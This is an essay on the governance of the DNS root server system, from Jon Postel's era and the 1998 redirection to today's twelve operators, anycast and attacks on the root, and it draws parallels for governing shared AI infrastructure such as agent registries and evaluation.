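# What the internet root server system teaches about governing shared AI infrastructure

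## How the domain name root works and what shared AI infrastructure means

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use to reach one another. The root zone, at the top of this system, is a single small file that lists every top-level domain (such as .com, .de and .org) and the servers responsible for it. Twelve independent organisations, the root server operators, publish this file from about two thousand machines around the world without a common contract that binds them.

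The root server system matters to AI governance because it has worked for decades as a service that nearly everyone depends on and no single company or government runs. Published comparisons between AI and the internet seldom discuss it. Most use as their model either ICANN, the California non-profit that has coordinated domain names since 1998, or the IETF, the body that writes internet technical standards. Parallels between AI and the root servers are therefore mostly inference. They also depend on how the root works, because much of what makes it governable is that it does so little.

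### One lookup

When someone types www.example.com into a browser, the computer passes the name to a recursive resolver, a server that an internet provider or employer runs for many users. If the resolver has no stored information about the name, it queries a root server. The root server doesn't have the address for www.example.com, so it returns a referral, which is a list of the servers for .com. The resolver sends the same query to one of those servers and receives a referral to the servers for example.com. One of these gives it the address, which it passes back to the browser. The whole process takes milliseconds. Geoff Huston explains in *The root of the DNS* (2025), an article for APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry, that the resolver only needs to know the address of at least one root server in advance and can discover the rest.

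Resolvers cache the answers they receive. Each answer carries a time to live, typically 48 hours for answers from the root, and the resolver keeps the answer for that long. If any of its users wants another name ending in .com during that time, the resolver skips the root. Ken Renard, who works for one of the root server operators, warned in ICANN's public briefing *How it Works* (2026) that the textbook picture misleads because it neglects this cache.

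Koch, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Anycast in Context*, measured how often users need the root servers. They took two days of traffic from most of the root servers in April 2018, excluded queries that no user was waiting for, and divided the rest by Microsoft's counts of the users behind each resolver. Most users needed the root about once a day. Excluding those queries matters because 31 billion of the 51.9 billion daily queries were for names that do not exist, many of them from browsers probing their local network or from faulty software. Such junk queries help explain how the total could exceed 130 billion a day by early 2025, as Huston reported, even though people rarely need the root.

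Caching also limits the harm when root servers fail. Huston considered what would happen if every root server became unreachable. Resolvers would keep answering from their caches, but names would stop resolving as the cached entries expired. If refresh times fall evenly across the 48 hours, about a quarter of a resolver's top-level entries would expire in the first twelve hours and all of them within two days. Some resolvers would lose theirs sooner. A 2012 presentation at DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators, listed two resolver programs that by default kept nothing for longer than a day. An outage of an hour or two would do little harm, but a week-long outage would be a disaster.

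The experimental evidence is less comforting, though it comes from a harsher setting. *When the Dike Breaks* (Moura, Heidemann and colleagues, 2018) reports simulated attacks on the servers of a trial domain, which about 9,000 measurement devices were querying. With full caches, about half the clients still got answers during a total outage. When half of all packets were lost, nearly every client got an answer, though slowly. But each device looked up a different name, so none could benefit from an answer cached for another. At the root, all the users of a resolver share one cached entry for .com, so a larger proportion should keep getting answers during an outage.

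Real attacks fit that guess. The operators run thirteen server identities, lettered A to M, and *Defending Root DNS Servers Against DDoS Using Layered Defenses* (2022) records that floods of traffic in 2002, 2007 and 2015 degraded several of them. Moura and colleagues knew of no report that users had noticed an outage from attacks on the root. But users did notice in October 2016, when an attack disrupted Twitter and Netflix by hitting Dyn, a company that hosted DNS records for individual websites. Moura and colleagues thought cache lifetimes explained much of the difference, since many websites keep theirs short in order to redirect visitors quickly. RSSAC, the operators' advisory committee at ICANN, concluded in its *Statement Concerning The Impact of the Unavailability of a Single Root Server* (2016) that losing any one root server would cause no immediate instability. So an operator can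 fail, or fall out with the others, without causing an emergency, which is true of few services that people call critical.

### One change to the root zone

The root servers only hold copies. Lars-Johan Liman of Netnod, the Swedish operator, gave an example at the ICANN briefing that shows who decides what the copies contain. In his example, the registry for .se, Sweden's top-level domain, wants to change the set of servers that answers for .se.

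The registry files a request with IANA, which maintains the root zone's contents and whose work is now done by PTI, an ICANN affiliate. According to IANA's *Root Zone Change Request Process* (2013), staff check that the request is complete, test the technical details, ask the domain's contacts to agree, and look for any special obligations or regulatory requirements. If the change would effectively transfer the domain to someone else, they treat it as a redelegation, which has its own criteria. They then repeat the technical tests in case something broke while the request was waiting.

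The approved change goes to the Root Zone Maintainer, Verisign, which compiles the file. Verisign is an American company that also runs .com and .net, and it has done this job since 1993. In *Verisign and ICANN Renew Root Zone Maintainer Service Agreement*, Verisign executive Pat Kane reported that the contract was renewed in October 2024 for another eight years. Under ICANN's *Root Zone Maintainer Service Agreement* (2016), Verisign may run its own technical checks and must report its findings to ICANN, which consults the registry and makes the final decision. If ICANN confirms the change, Verisign must process it, and ICANN covers Verisign against most outside claims that result. Verisign then edits the file, signs the new version cryptographically so that resolvers can detect tampering, and puts it on a distribution server.

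The twelve operators fetch it from there. Liman said the rest is automatic and a new version probably reaches 90% of the machines in less than two minutes. The operators don't add or remove anything. They also have no say in which top-level domains exist. As Huston stressed in APNIC's *Governance of the DNS root zone* (2025), ICANN's policy forums decide that for generic names, while an international standard supplies the two-letter country codes.

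Renard described the split between checking, compiling and publishing as a deliberate security feature, meant to keep any one organisation from changing the root alone. "We are just the IT department in the basement," he said of the operators. The split is real, but the roles overlap. Verisign compiles the file, runs two of the thirteen root servers and, as the registry for .com, submits requests of its own. ICANN also runs a root server. Because Verisign signs the file, any unauthorised change it made would carry a valid signature. The safeguards against that are the contract and the fact that anyone can download the file and see what has changed.

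### Why there is only one root

The DNS protocol does not force a resolver to use this file. Whoever configures the resolver can point it at other servers with a different list, and around 2000 several groups were inviting people to do so. The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), the IETF's architecture committee, argued against this in *IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root* (2000), which engineers usually cite as RFC 2826.

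Its first argument was that a name is useful because it leads to the same place for the person who sends it and the person who receives it. With several public roots, two people who click the same link through different internet providers could land on different sites. The Board added that the protocol cannot detect or resolve such a conflict, because a computer takes the first answer it gets. Dividing the names between authorities does not help either. If one authority assigned all names with an odd number of characters and another assigned all names with an even number, both would have to accept that rule, and there would again be one name space under one set of rules. Finally, resolvers get the addresses of the root servers from configuration data outside the DNS. This data is often years out of date, so it is very hard to withdraw trust from a root server that has turned malicious. For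 that reason, the Board wanted slow and closely coordinated management.

RFC 2826, a memo from the Internet Architecture Board, concluded that a second public root was "not technically feasible". In *Competing DNS Roots*, Milton Mueller (2001) replied that this was literally false, since rival roots were already running on the same protocol and software. He argued that whether they were worth the confusion was a question of economics and policy, on which engineers had no special authority. In the mailing-list thread *RFC 2826 IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root*, a network operator more bluntly called the memo political. Someone who had sat on the Board at the time denied that any political discussion had taken place.

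Mueller also distinguished alternative roots that contradict ICANN's list from those that extend it. The alternative roots of the day copied the whole list and added domains of their own. New.net, a venture-backed company, added twenty in the spring of 2001. Its users could still reach every name on ICANN's list, but nobody else could reach the new ones. Mueller thought this was a healthy outlet for unmet demand. ICANN had charged each applicant a non-refundable $50,000, received requests for nearly 300 top-level names, and approved seven. Mueller argued that ICANN had nothing to fear from competitors if it really had the community's consent.

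Mueller was right on the narrow point, and the Board partly concedes it in its memo, which describes every resolver as delegating the root to servers "of its choice". But a root that only extends the list is still open to the Board's first argument, because a name that works for only some users has lost most of its value as a name. The extension also conflicts with the main root once the main root assigns the same string to someone else, as ICANN did in 2000 with .biz, which a small alternative registry was already running.

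Few people switched to an alternative root. Mueller cites an estimate that 0.3% of the world's name servers pointed to one by mid-2000. He attributed this to a network effect, in which customers do not buy names that hardly anyone can reach, and providers do not adopt a root that holds hardly any names their customers want. The rivals were also short of money and bad at working together. ICANN also discouraged competing roots. In *ICANN and Antitrust*, Froomkin and Lemley (2001) noted that it required applicants for new domains to show that their plans would not enable such roots, a condition they thought raised antitrust concerns. The grievance later shrank because ICANN added top-level domains in the 2010s, and by March 2025 the root zone held 1,443 of them.

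The network effect that keeps names consistent also keeps users from leaving, so dissatisfied users can hardly put pressure on whoever controls the list by switching to another. Mueller thought that only a very large player could overcome this effect, such as a major internet provider, a browser maker or the government of a populous country. Everyone else has to seek correction through the institution that controls the list. Although there can be only one list, more than one party can publish it. Some two thousand machines already serve identical copies, and a resolver can now download the whole file and do without the root servers.

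### Shared AI infrastructure

Shared AI infrastructure is a service that many AI developers or users rely on and that none of them should control alone. A popular chatbot meets only the first condition. It has many users, but its maker's rivals do not depend on it, and nobody expects the maker to share control. A directory that every company's software uses to find other companies' software meets both conditions, because competitors would all depend on it.

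Agent protocols and registries come closest to the DNS. An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that acts by calling on tools such as a search engine or a booking system. A protocol gives these exchanges a common format, and a registry lists which tools and agents exist and who is responsible for them. *AI Tool Discovery at Scale* (2026) proposes using the DNS itself to find tools. Tools would sit under domains such as weather.tools, and a resolver would keep a cached copy of the domain tree, match requests against it by meaning, and in most cases contact only the server at the end of the branch. In 2000, the IAB expected something similar: directories that would accept vague requests and return ordinary unique names.

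Verification hardware consists of circuits and secret keys inside an AI chip that let an outsider check claims about, for example, the chip's authenticity or location. Whoever holds the master keys can vouch for every chip that relies on them, so the main problem is custody of the keys.

Independent evaluation means testing of a model's abilities and behaviour by someone other than its developer. Governments and the public may rely on the results, but the evaluator often needs the developer's cooperation to access the model. The argument for a single root is weak here, because it is informative when two evaluators test the same model and disagree. The confusion the IAB described arises when two registries assign the same name to different tools.

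Three questions apply to every case: who gave the governing body its authority, who can correct it, and who could take it over. The first is about legitimacy, which means that those affected accept the body's authority, either because they had a say in it or because it works well. The second is about accountability. The third is about capture, which happens when one of the interests the body exists to serve or restrain takes it over.

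Verisign's authority as Root Zone Maintainer came from agreements with the US government until the government withdrew in 2016, and now comes from its contract with ICANN. On paper, this arrangement can be corrected, because ICANN's *Root Zone Maintainer Agreement (RZMA)* allows a consensus process in ICANN's community to require ICANN to move the job to another provider after three years. But Verisign writes the plan for its own replacement. In 2016 the plan had to be acceptable to both sides, but ICANN's *First Amendment to the Root Zone Maintainer Service Agreement* (2024) lets Verisign update it at its sole discretion, provided it considers ICANN's views in good faith.

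Capture is harder to establish, as ICANN's early years show. Froomkin and Lemley observed that industries and groups with a stake in ICANN's decisions chose half its board. Mueller found that nearly all the winners of the seven new domains had close ties to ICANN or to the Internet Society, an allied body. Capture could explain those choices, but so could the caution of a young organisation that preferred applicants it already knew. The list of winners alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

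## Jon Postel's control of the root, 1983 to 1998

Until 1998, authority over the root rested largely with Jon Postel, an engineer at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (ISI). He kept the internet's lists of technical parameters under research contracts with DARPA, a US military agency. This work came to be known as the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, or IANA, according to the US government's account in the Federal Register (1998). Through IANA, Postel decided which top-level domains entered the root zone and who could publish it, although no statute gave him either power.

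### From a test server to thirteen letters

Postel and his colleague Paul Mockapetris published the design of the DNS in 1983 and set up the first root server at ISI a year later, to test the software. RSSAC's *History of the Root Server System* (2016) lists four servers by 1985: two at ISI, one at SRI International, which registered computers for the military network, and one at the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory. The Army laboratory had volunteered, partly so that the military network would still have a root server if it had to disconnect from the research network.

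In July 1987, poor service on NSFNET, a new academic network, led engineers at an IETF meeting to spend an hour discussing root servers. They agreed to add three more, at the University of Maryland, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and NASA's Ames Research Center. Maryland and Rensselaer each had someone at the meeting, but the engineers nominated NASA in its absence. The Air Force also added a server that year. In 1991, NORDUnet, the Nordic university network, became the first root server operator outside the United States.

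Other organizations got root servers by asking Postel. Network Solutions (NSI), which had won the contract to register civilian domain names, asked around 1993 whether it could add one, and he agreed. He also agreed when the Internet Software Consortium, which maintained the most widely used DNS server program, asked in 1994. Paul Vixie, who made the Consortium's request with a colleague, later wrote in the mailing-list thread *Root Authority* that he wasn't sure Postel had any "authority" either. Postel's decisions counted because people followed him.

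By then the list was running out of room. A resolver that starts up asks one root server for the names and addresses of all of them, and the reply had to fit in 512 bytes. According to ICANNWiki, the standard set this limit because some networks then could not carry a larger DNS packet without splitting it. Vixie and Bill Manning of ISI found they could shorten the reply by giving every server a name under the same domain, root-servers.net, because the DNS format lets a reply spell out a repeated ending once and refer back to it afterwards. In 1995 the nine existing servers received the letters A to I, and in January 1997 Postel added J, K, L and M.

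A reply listing thirteen root servers takes 436 bytes: 17 for the fixed parts, 47 for the first server, whose name appears in full, and 31 for each of the other twelve. Fifteen servers would have fitted in the packet, at 498 bytes, but sixteen would not, so thirteen left a small margin. Packet size is no longer the reason for having thirteen. Six root servers gained addresses in the newer IPv6 format in 2008, and those alone took a full reply past 600 bytes.

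### How Postel chose the last operators

RSSAC had to reconstruct Postel's criteria for the four new places from interviews in 2015. Postel chose regions that needed a server, judging need mainly from a map of international connections. The host needed good connections within its region and to the rest of the world. It had to show the widest possible support among the people it would serve, and it had to answer every query without filtering.

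Europe had only one server, and several parties were willing to run a second. Postel told them to agree among themselves, and they settled on RIPE NCC, the European address registry, because it was neutral and technically capable. Asia had no server, and its first went to WIDE, a Japanese networking organisation. The K server moved to London in May 1997 and the M server to Japan in August.

Postel handled country-code domains much the same way. Weinberg writes in *ICANN, "Internet Stability," and New Top Level Domains* that the interested parties in a country had to agree on a manager before Postel would add its domain, and that he left them to settle their own disputes. By early 1994 he had created more than a hundred of these domains and was adding one about every sixteen days. The method cost almost nothing, and it gave each choice some legitimacy because many of those affected had already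 agreed to it.

Little of this was written down. *Operational Criteria for Root Name Servers* (Manning and Vixie, 1996) set out requirements for hardware, software and connectivity, but as information for the community, not as a standard. A separate draft by Manning listed "possible" grounds for selecting operators, such as whether an organisation was likely to survive and prosper. It also mentioned an operations contract, but no contract common to all the operators followed. *In whose domain*, by Mitchell, Bradner and Claffy, counted Postel's role and the operators' unpaid service among the responsibilities that the early internet had informally placed in "trusted hands".

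### The redirection of January 1998

That informality became harder to sustain once domain names were worth money. In 1995 NSI began charging $50 a year for names that had been free. Postel wanted competition, and in 1996 he proposed up to 150 new top-level domains run by new registries. After a long dispute over such plans, a group of registrars called CORE prepared to open seven new domains.

In an exchange in *Jon Postel's papers* (Carpenter, 2025), John Gilmore, who took part in CORE and sat with Postel on the board of the Internet Society, explained that NSI could make the seven domains unusable. If Postel added them, NSI could refuse to load them on its A server, from which the other root servers copied the root zone.

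But the operators did not have to copy from NSI. In May 1997 one of them wrote in the mailing-list thread *eDNS* that NSI published the root zone only because IANA had asked it to, and that the writer would use another source if IANA said so. A month later an article in the Boston Globe (1997) warned that the operators could point their machines away from NSI, and said nobody was sure whether NSI would have legal recourse.

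On 28 January 1998, Postel asked the root server operators to copy the root zone from an IANA machine, dnsroot.iana.org. He called this a "small step" towards a time when IANA would edit and publish the root itself. He promised that the data would stay the same, and it did, because IANA copied the file from NSI and passed it on. Simon (2002), a doctoral researcher, obtained the signed message from Postel and posted it to a mailing-list thread called *anyone remember when the root servers were hi-jacked?* Tech Monitor reported in February 1998 that Postel dated the start to 23 January. Simon believed that an earlier, unsigned version of the message had gone out, which may explain the gap.

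The number of operators who complied is less clear. Tech Monitor reported five of the twelve other servers. A later Wired profile of Postel gave eight, and Gilmore remembered more than half. Eight is plausible because eight of the thirteen servers remain after excluding NSI's two and the three that belonged to NASA and the military. But Postel named nobody in his messages, and five is the figure reported at the time. On either count, most operators outside NSI and the federal government seem to have done as he asked.

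By Gilmore's account, Postel started with the operators most likely to agree, and one he approached later, probably the Army's, alerted NSI. NSI took the matter to Ira Magaziner, President Clinton's adviser on internet policy, who had a heated telephone call with Postel and the university's lawyers on about 30 January. Gilmore summed up Magaziner's message as "Put those back or you'll never work on the Internet again". Gilmore had a stake in the outcome and was writing 27 years later, but sources from the time support the outline of his account. *History of unannounced changes to the DNS core* (Donelan, 2003) quotes a press report in which Becky Burr of the Commerce Department complained that Postel had not consulted the government. Late on 3 February, Postel wrote to the operators that the "test" was complete and asked them to go back to NSI's server.

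Magaziner was milder in public. He told Tech Monitor that IANA was within its rights to run such a test, although the timing was "a bit dicey", and that he did not expect it to happen again.

### A test or a transfer of control

Dave Crocker, an engineer who defended Postel in the same thread as Simon, maintained that it really was a test. Everyone else copied NSI's file, so Postel needed to know that the other servers could switch if NSI began to act on its own. *Controlling the Internet*, which its author wrote in 1997 but held back until 2003, warned that NSI could use a software flaw to seize control of the name space. Magaziner also said that similar tests had taken place before.

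Simon disputes this reading because the request of 28 January describes a transition and contains neither the word "test" nor any plan to switch back. The operators Simon interviewed said that Postel had presented it to them in the same way. The word appears only in Postel's statement to the press and in the message that ended the episode, and Magaziner told Simon that Postel had suggested calling it a test on the telephone to save face. Simon concluded that Postel was trying to put control of the root under IANA, where he honestly thought it belonged, and was neither hijacking the root nor running a technical test.

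*Le grand coup d'État du DNS de 1998* (Bortzmeyer, 2010) more bluntly calls the 1998 episode a failed coup and says it proved that the US government was stronger than the "internet community". The operators' official history did not cover the episode until its second version, which has a new section on 1998 according to *Reviewing RSSAC023v2* (McConachie, 2020).

Simon's argument is stronger, though the two readings overlap. If Postel feared that NSI would refuse an update, he had reason both to check that the other servers could switch and to leave them switched. But nothing in the documents indicates that he told the operators it was a test when he asked them to take part.

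Whatever Postel intended, he needed only the operators' consent to carry out the redirection, not access to NSI's server, and most seem to have consented within days on the basis of an email. The US government had no obvious way to give orders to operators in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so it got the change reversed by pressuring Postel, whom they all followed. Because the operators trusted him, he could both make and reverse the change quickly.

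The operators' power also had a limit, because they could safely change the root's contents against the wishes of whoever compiled the file only if nearly all of them acted together. If Postel had added CORE's seven domains to IANA's copy after eight servers had switched to it, those eight would have listed the new domains and the other five would not. Whether a resolver could find a new name would then have depended on which server it queried. The Internet Architecture Board warned about this confusion two years later.

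The root server operators still had that option after 1998. In an interview that Declan (2005) circulated, Axel Pawlik of RIPE NCC thought that if Washington vetoed a top-level domain that ICANN had approved, the operators would probably publish it anyway.

### The founding of ICANN

The US government was already reforming the DNS when the redirection happened, and officials were about to release their first proposal, the Green Paper. But the redirection forced them to address who was in charge in the meantime. Froomkin writes in *Wrong Turn in Cyberspace* that for years nobody had known exactly who had authority over the root. Officials ended the redirection and amended the government's contract with NSI to make clear that the government had final authority. Simon thought that Magaziner and Burr had intervened because they believed the engineers' own procedures lacked the legitimacy to decide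 how such important resources were used.

The final policy statement, the White Paper of June 1998, proposed a new source of legitimacy, a private non-profit corporation with an international board. The corporation would set policy for names and addresses and oversee the root server system, and its procedures were to protect it against capture by "a self-interested faction". The government left the private sector to create this body and promised to recognise it.

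Postel and his lawyer, Joe Sims, drew up the corporation that became ICANN. As Froomkin describes the plan, Postel would be chief technical officer, and a board of respected neutrals would lend their prestige to his decisions. The organisers chose board members who had stayed out of the disputes over domain names, so few members knew much about the DNS. They recruited the board behind closed doors, which caused a good deal of suspicion. The plan relied on Postel's reputation to make up for these weaknesses.

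Postel died on 16 October 1998, when the plans were nearly complete. ICANN went ahead without the person nearly everyone in the field trusted, and its authority came instead from contracts with the Commerce Department.

His death also ended the appointment of root server operators. He had left J with NSI and L at ISI until he could find permanent hosts for them, and RSSAC records that no one was then left to do so. J stayed with NSI, which Verisign bought in 2000, and that is how Verisign came to run a second root server. L went to ICANN in 1999, along with staff and other assets from the university. Nobody has designated a new operator since. Postel's power to appoint operators had rested on his personal standing, which he could not pass on, and he left no written procedure for appointing them.

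In December 1998 the operators held their first formal meeting. They agreed to run their servers reliably for the common good, to invest enough to do so responsibly, to give proper notice and help with any handover, and to recognise one another as operators. They also agreed to take the root data from IANA, which had meant following Postel eleven months earlier but now meant following an office about to pass to ICANN.

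## Twelve operators without a common contract

Postel's choices still largely determine who runs the root servers. Nine of the twelve operators are American, and three of those nine are US government bodies. The other three operators are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Verisign holds two of the thirteen root server identities, so American organisations hold ten in total. The table follows the list in *RootViz*, a presentation by Moura (2026) on monitoring the root.

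| Letter | Operator | Type | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, J | Verisign | Company, registry for .com and .net | United States |
| B | Information Sciences Institute, University of Southern California | University | United States |
| C | Cogent | Network provider | United States |
| D | University of Maryland | University | United States |
| E | NASA | Government agency | United States |
| F | Internet Systems Consortium (ISC) | Non-profit software developer | United States |
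| G | Defense Information Systems Agency | Government agency, military | United States |
| H | Army Research Laboratory | Government agency, military | United States |
| I | Netnod | Operator of internet exchange points | Sweden |
| K | RIPE NCC | Regional address registry | Netherlands |
| L | ICANN | Non-profit coordinating body | United States |
| M | WIDE Project | Research consortium | Japan |

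### Money and agreements

Nobody pays the operators for this service, so each finds the money in its own way. At ICANN's March 2026 briefing, Liman said that Netnod sells other DNS services from the same machines, while RIPE NCC uses part of its members' fees. ISC gives its software away and still spends millions of dollars on its root server. Its representative Jeff Osborn, who chairs RSSAC, told government delegates in ICANN's *GAC Meeting with the RSSAC* (2026) that money kept him up at night. Liman was less worried, and although rising hardware prices had made Netnod buy fewer servers, he thought it could stop buying for three years without trouble.

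Huston (2025), in *The Governance of the Root of the DNS*, writes that the internet has been "living on borrowed time" with this funding. The only bilateral agreement he mentions is ICANN's contract with Verisign, which covers compiling the root zone, not serving it. Operators make their own arrangements with the networks and data centres that host their machines.

Operators publish promises instead of signing a common contract. RSSAC lists what it expects of them and recommends that each state publicly whether it complies. RIPE NCC (2026) did so point by point for the K server. In USC/ISI's *B-Root Statement of Operational Principles*, the university promises to publish the root zone unmodified "unless otherwise directed by appropriate authority", a phrase that leaves open whose direction would count.

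The engineer Karl Auerbach thought such promises were too weak. In his 2005 CircleID article *About Those Root Servers*, he praised the operators' work but argued that users could only take it on faith that it would continue. An operator short of money could charge for access, sell faster answers, mine the queries for marketing data or skimp on backups. A government at war could order its military operator to send false answers to the enemy. Auerbach wanted enforceable contracts that any internet user could invoke. Since no contract can reliably bind a state's armed forces, he suggested that it might be time to replace the military operators.

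Technical changes have since reduced some of these dangers. The root zone has carried signatures since 2010, so resolvers that check them can reject false answers. Many resolvers now send the root servers only the last part of a name, such as .com, so the operators can learn little from the queries, and Renard said that the operators never sell query data. But signatures don't help when an operator runs out of money or neglects its backups, and Auerbach's argument still applies to those cases.

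### The eleven principles

In 2018 RSSAC set out the norms behind the operators' work as eleven principles. It published them again with explanations in RSSAC's *Principles Guiding the Operation of the Public Root Server System* (2021), which engineers call RSSAC055. Shortened from the list in ICANN's *Root Servers Principles*, they are:

1. A global internet needs a single public name space in which every name is unique.
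2. The data in the root comes from IANA.
3. The system must be stable, reliable and resilient for all users.
4. Diversity in how the operators work is a strength.
5. The architecture should change only as technology evolves and when there is a demonstrated technical need.
6. The IETF defines how the DNS protocol works.
7. Operators must act with integrity and for the common good of the internet.
8. Operators must be transparent.
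9. Operators must collaborate and engage with those who have a stake in the service.
10. Operators must be autonomous and independent.
11. Operators must be neutral and impartial.

The second principle settles in advance what the operators publish, which would otherwise be the hardest question. Operators who accept it have no reason to negotiate over the file's contents, and a user can expect the same answer from all of them.

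The operators are autonomous from one another as well as from ICANN and governments. RSSAC (2019) distinguished independence in organisation, finance, engineering design and daily operations. The stated purpose of this independence was to prevent capture of the whole system by a body that might depart from the principles. But it also weakens accountability, because nobody can instruct an operator. Huston complained that the operators lack "visible accountability" to the people who depend on them.

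Neutrality means answering every valid query on the same terms, whatever its origin or top-level domain. According to the root server operators' *FAQ*, they may politely decline or ignore requests to block a country or a domain. They make exceptions for queries that are part of an attack or have source addresses reserved for special purposes. Outsiders can test much of this by sending queries from different countries and comparing the answers. Other governments have noticed that neutrality is harder to guarantee for the three operators that belong to the US government.

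Technical diversity is meant to ensure that one flaw cannot stop every server. The root server operators' *Root Server System 2026 Technical Diversity Report* (2026) lists three families of operating system (FreeBSD, Linux and NetBSD), four name-server programs and six kinds of server hardware, but does not give each one's share. Osborn said the operators try to have no more than a couple of organisations using the same name-server program, but with twelve operators and four programs, at least one program must have three or more users.

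### How ICANN, Verisign and the operators restrain one another

ICANN controls the contents of the root zone and Verisign compiles and signs it, but neither controls most of the machines that publish it. ICANN runs only one of the thirteen root servers and has no contract that lets it command the rest. The operators other than ICANN and Verisign hold no signing key, so they can't write a root zone that resolvers would accept as genuine.

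The operators could refuse a new version of the root zone and keep serving the old one. If only one did, resolvers would still get the new version from the other servers most of the time. A refusal would have much effect only if nearly all the operators joined it, as most of those outside NSI and the federal government did for Postel in 1998.

It is also unclear how anyone would dismiss an operator. The list of root servers is part of the root zone, so ICANN and Verisign could technically delete an operator's entry. Auerbach wanted a new oversight body to have that kind of power. But much resolver software comes with the list built in, as IANA's *Root Name Servers* notes, so a deleted operator would probably keep receiving queries. There is also no agreed procedure for removing an operator, even one that wants to leave. Liman said, "I cannot quit; I am stuck here."

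So each party can obstruct the others more easily than it can replace them. This makes it hard for any one party to seize the root suddenly, but it also makes it hard to replace an operator that does its job badly.

### Meetings, alert tests and spoken keys

The operators settle their joint business at three meetings a year, usually held alongside IETF meetings rather than ICANN's, and publish short minutes. On 19 July 2026, 39 people from all twelve organisations met in Vienna and online, according to the operators' *July 2026 Meeting Report* (2026). Two operators had volunteered to pay the expenses of that meeting and the next.

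The operators regularly test their alert system, which reaches people by text message, telephone and email. Liman said he could make one call and telephones would ring in about fifty places. The operators have never needed the system for a major problem, but the tests turn up small faults. The root server operators' *November 2024 Meeting Report* (2024) records that a few people missed the text message that month, probably because their phones were roaming, though everyone got the alert some other way.

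At the meeting, the organisers also generate a new shared key, which the operators use to check that nobody has tampered with the root zone on its way from Verisign's distribution server. Everyone present says a word or phrase of their choice aloud, and the organisers combine these as a source of randomness for the key, which they distribute afterwards. The key protects only the delivery of the file and is unrelated to the keys that sign the root zone.

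The meetings also serve as a kind of peer review. In Vienna, Netnod's engineers explained the design of the I server and took questions from the other operators. Verisign described its safeguards for producing and signing the root zone.

The same minutes show the limits of peer review. The operators track who has adopted RPKI, a system in which the holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed statement of which network may announce it. In July 2026, eight of the thirteen identities had such statements for both of their addresses, and H had one only for its IPv6 address. The entries for C, E, G and L (ICANN's own server) were blank. The other operators can point this out three times a year, but they can't make anyone act on it.

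### Anycast

Anycast lets many machines in different places share one internet address, which would ordinarily lead to a single machine. Each site announces to neighbouring networks that it can deliver traffic for that address, and routers send each packet along the route their routing rules select, usually to a nearby site. When a site fails and withdraws its announcement, routers send its traffic to another.

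Anycast also divides an attack among sites. The machines sending a flood are spread unevenly over the internet, and each reaches only the site its own network would normally use, so a few sites may be overwhelmed while users elsewhere notice nothing. The engineer David Conrad had this in mind two days after a large attack in October 2002, when someone on a mailing list asked how to protect the root servers. Conrad (2002), in *WP*, simply pointed to RFC 3258, a memo on serving DNS data from several machines with a shared address.

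An operator needs nobody's permission to add another machine for its existing letter. The address is already in the root zone, so the operator only has to find a host and announce the address from a new place. A fourteenth root server would require a new entry in the root zone, which would involve ICANN and Verisign. Netnod's *DNS root server FAQ* describes the use of anycast as "entirely up to each operator". When Netnod wrote that, the L root had 145 sites, the I root had 41, and the B root had one. B's operator did not adopt anycast until May 2017.

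The total still grew quickly. Liman says there were only thirteen machines until 2001. Auerbach put the number of sites above 100 in 2005, Netnod counted 372 servers in August 2014, and the root server operators counted 1,843 in April 2024. Liman put the figure at 2,015 in March 2026. Some of these are local sites that only nearby networks can reach, but every operator has at least one that serves the whole internet.

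This growth spread the service around the world without changing who was in charge of it. Sushil Pal, India's delegate at the meeting with Osborn, argued that anycast had dealt with delay but not with the concentration of root servers in a few places. David Lawrence, another RSSAC member, answered that almost every country in the room already had root server machines. Both points are fair, since a machine in Mumbai keeps traffic local but an organisation abroad usually controls the machine.

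### Attacks since 2002

Outsiders can measure the root servers without the operators' help. RIPE NCC runs RIPE Atlas, a network of about 14,500 devices in 180 countries that regularly query each root server directly, with no resolver or cache in between. RIPE's monitoring page, DNSMON, uses only the thousand or so devices in data centres. RootViz, which Moura built, uses all of them, including those in homes and offices, and counts how many fail to get an answer in each half hour. This kind of monitoring shows whether the root servers can be reached, but not whether users noticed any problem.

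On 21 October 2002 attackers flooded the root servers for about an hour. Naraine (2002) reported in *Massive DDoS Attack Hit DNS Root Servers* that nine of the thirteen were disrupted. Each server received 50 to 100 megabits per second, according to an engineers' report that van Beijnum (2003) summarised in *Root server DoS revisited*. A good home connection can carry that much today. CAIDA, an internet research group, called the impact on users "slight" in *Nameserver DoS Attack October 2002* and asked anyone with contrary data to get in touch.

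The February 2007 attack was closer to a test of anycast. It hit at least six root servers, and the two that suffered badly, G and L, had not yet adopted anycast.

On 30 November 2015, attackers sent the root servers valid queries for a single domain name for 160 minutes. The next day they did the same with another name for an hour. MalwareTips' *Internet core infrastructure hit in rare cyber-attack* reports up to five million queries per second at each affected server and slight timeouts at B, C, G and H. B still had only one site. CircleID's *Internet Root Servers Hit with Unusual DNS Amplification Attack* (2015) adds that the traffic saturated network connections near some of the servers.

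The largest attack in this record struck ten of the thirteen identities on 23 December 2025. It peaked at more than a terabit per second, roughly a thousand times the size of the 2002 flood, and ended in less than ten minutes, before the operators had taken any countermeasures. The root server operators wrote in *December 2025 DDoS against multiple DNS root servers* (2026) that they knew of no errors visible to users and expected at most small delays for some lookups.

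The root server operators' *March 2026 Meeting Report* (2026) uses DNSMON data to put the loss of availability at about 30% for two identities, about 15% for another two and less than 10% for four. The remaining five either had no loss or were not targets. In *Global timeout event root DNS*, Jesse Prins, who came across the event in RootViz without knowing the cause, reports timeouts of 10% to 60%. The two sets of figures need not conflict, because RootViz includes worse connections and counts devices that had a timeout, whereas DNSMON shows the share of queries that went unanswered.

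### Faults and a hijack

Floods are conspicuous and usually end by themselves. Quieter faults are a better guide to who can get something repaired.

In May 2024 Cogent's C server stopped receiving new versions of the root zone. It kept answering every query, but with data from 18 May. In a statement that Vixie (2024) posted in *C-root incident*, Cogent attributed this to an unrelated routing policy change that had also silenced the monitoring meant to catch such a fault. Cogent's team learned of the problem only when someone told them on 21 May, and C was up to date again the next afternoon.

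Outsiders could see the fault by comparing C with the other servers. Each version of the root zone has a serial number, and Bortzmeyer (2024), in *Strange things at C root name server*, noted that C still had the 18 May version when all the others had the 21 May version. Getting the fault repaired was harder. Mens (2024), in *Strange things at C root name server*, quoted a message describing a report to Cogent's help desk, whose staff "do not seem to understand that they manage a root name server".

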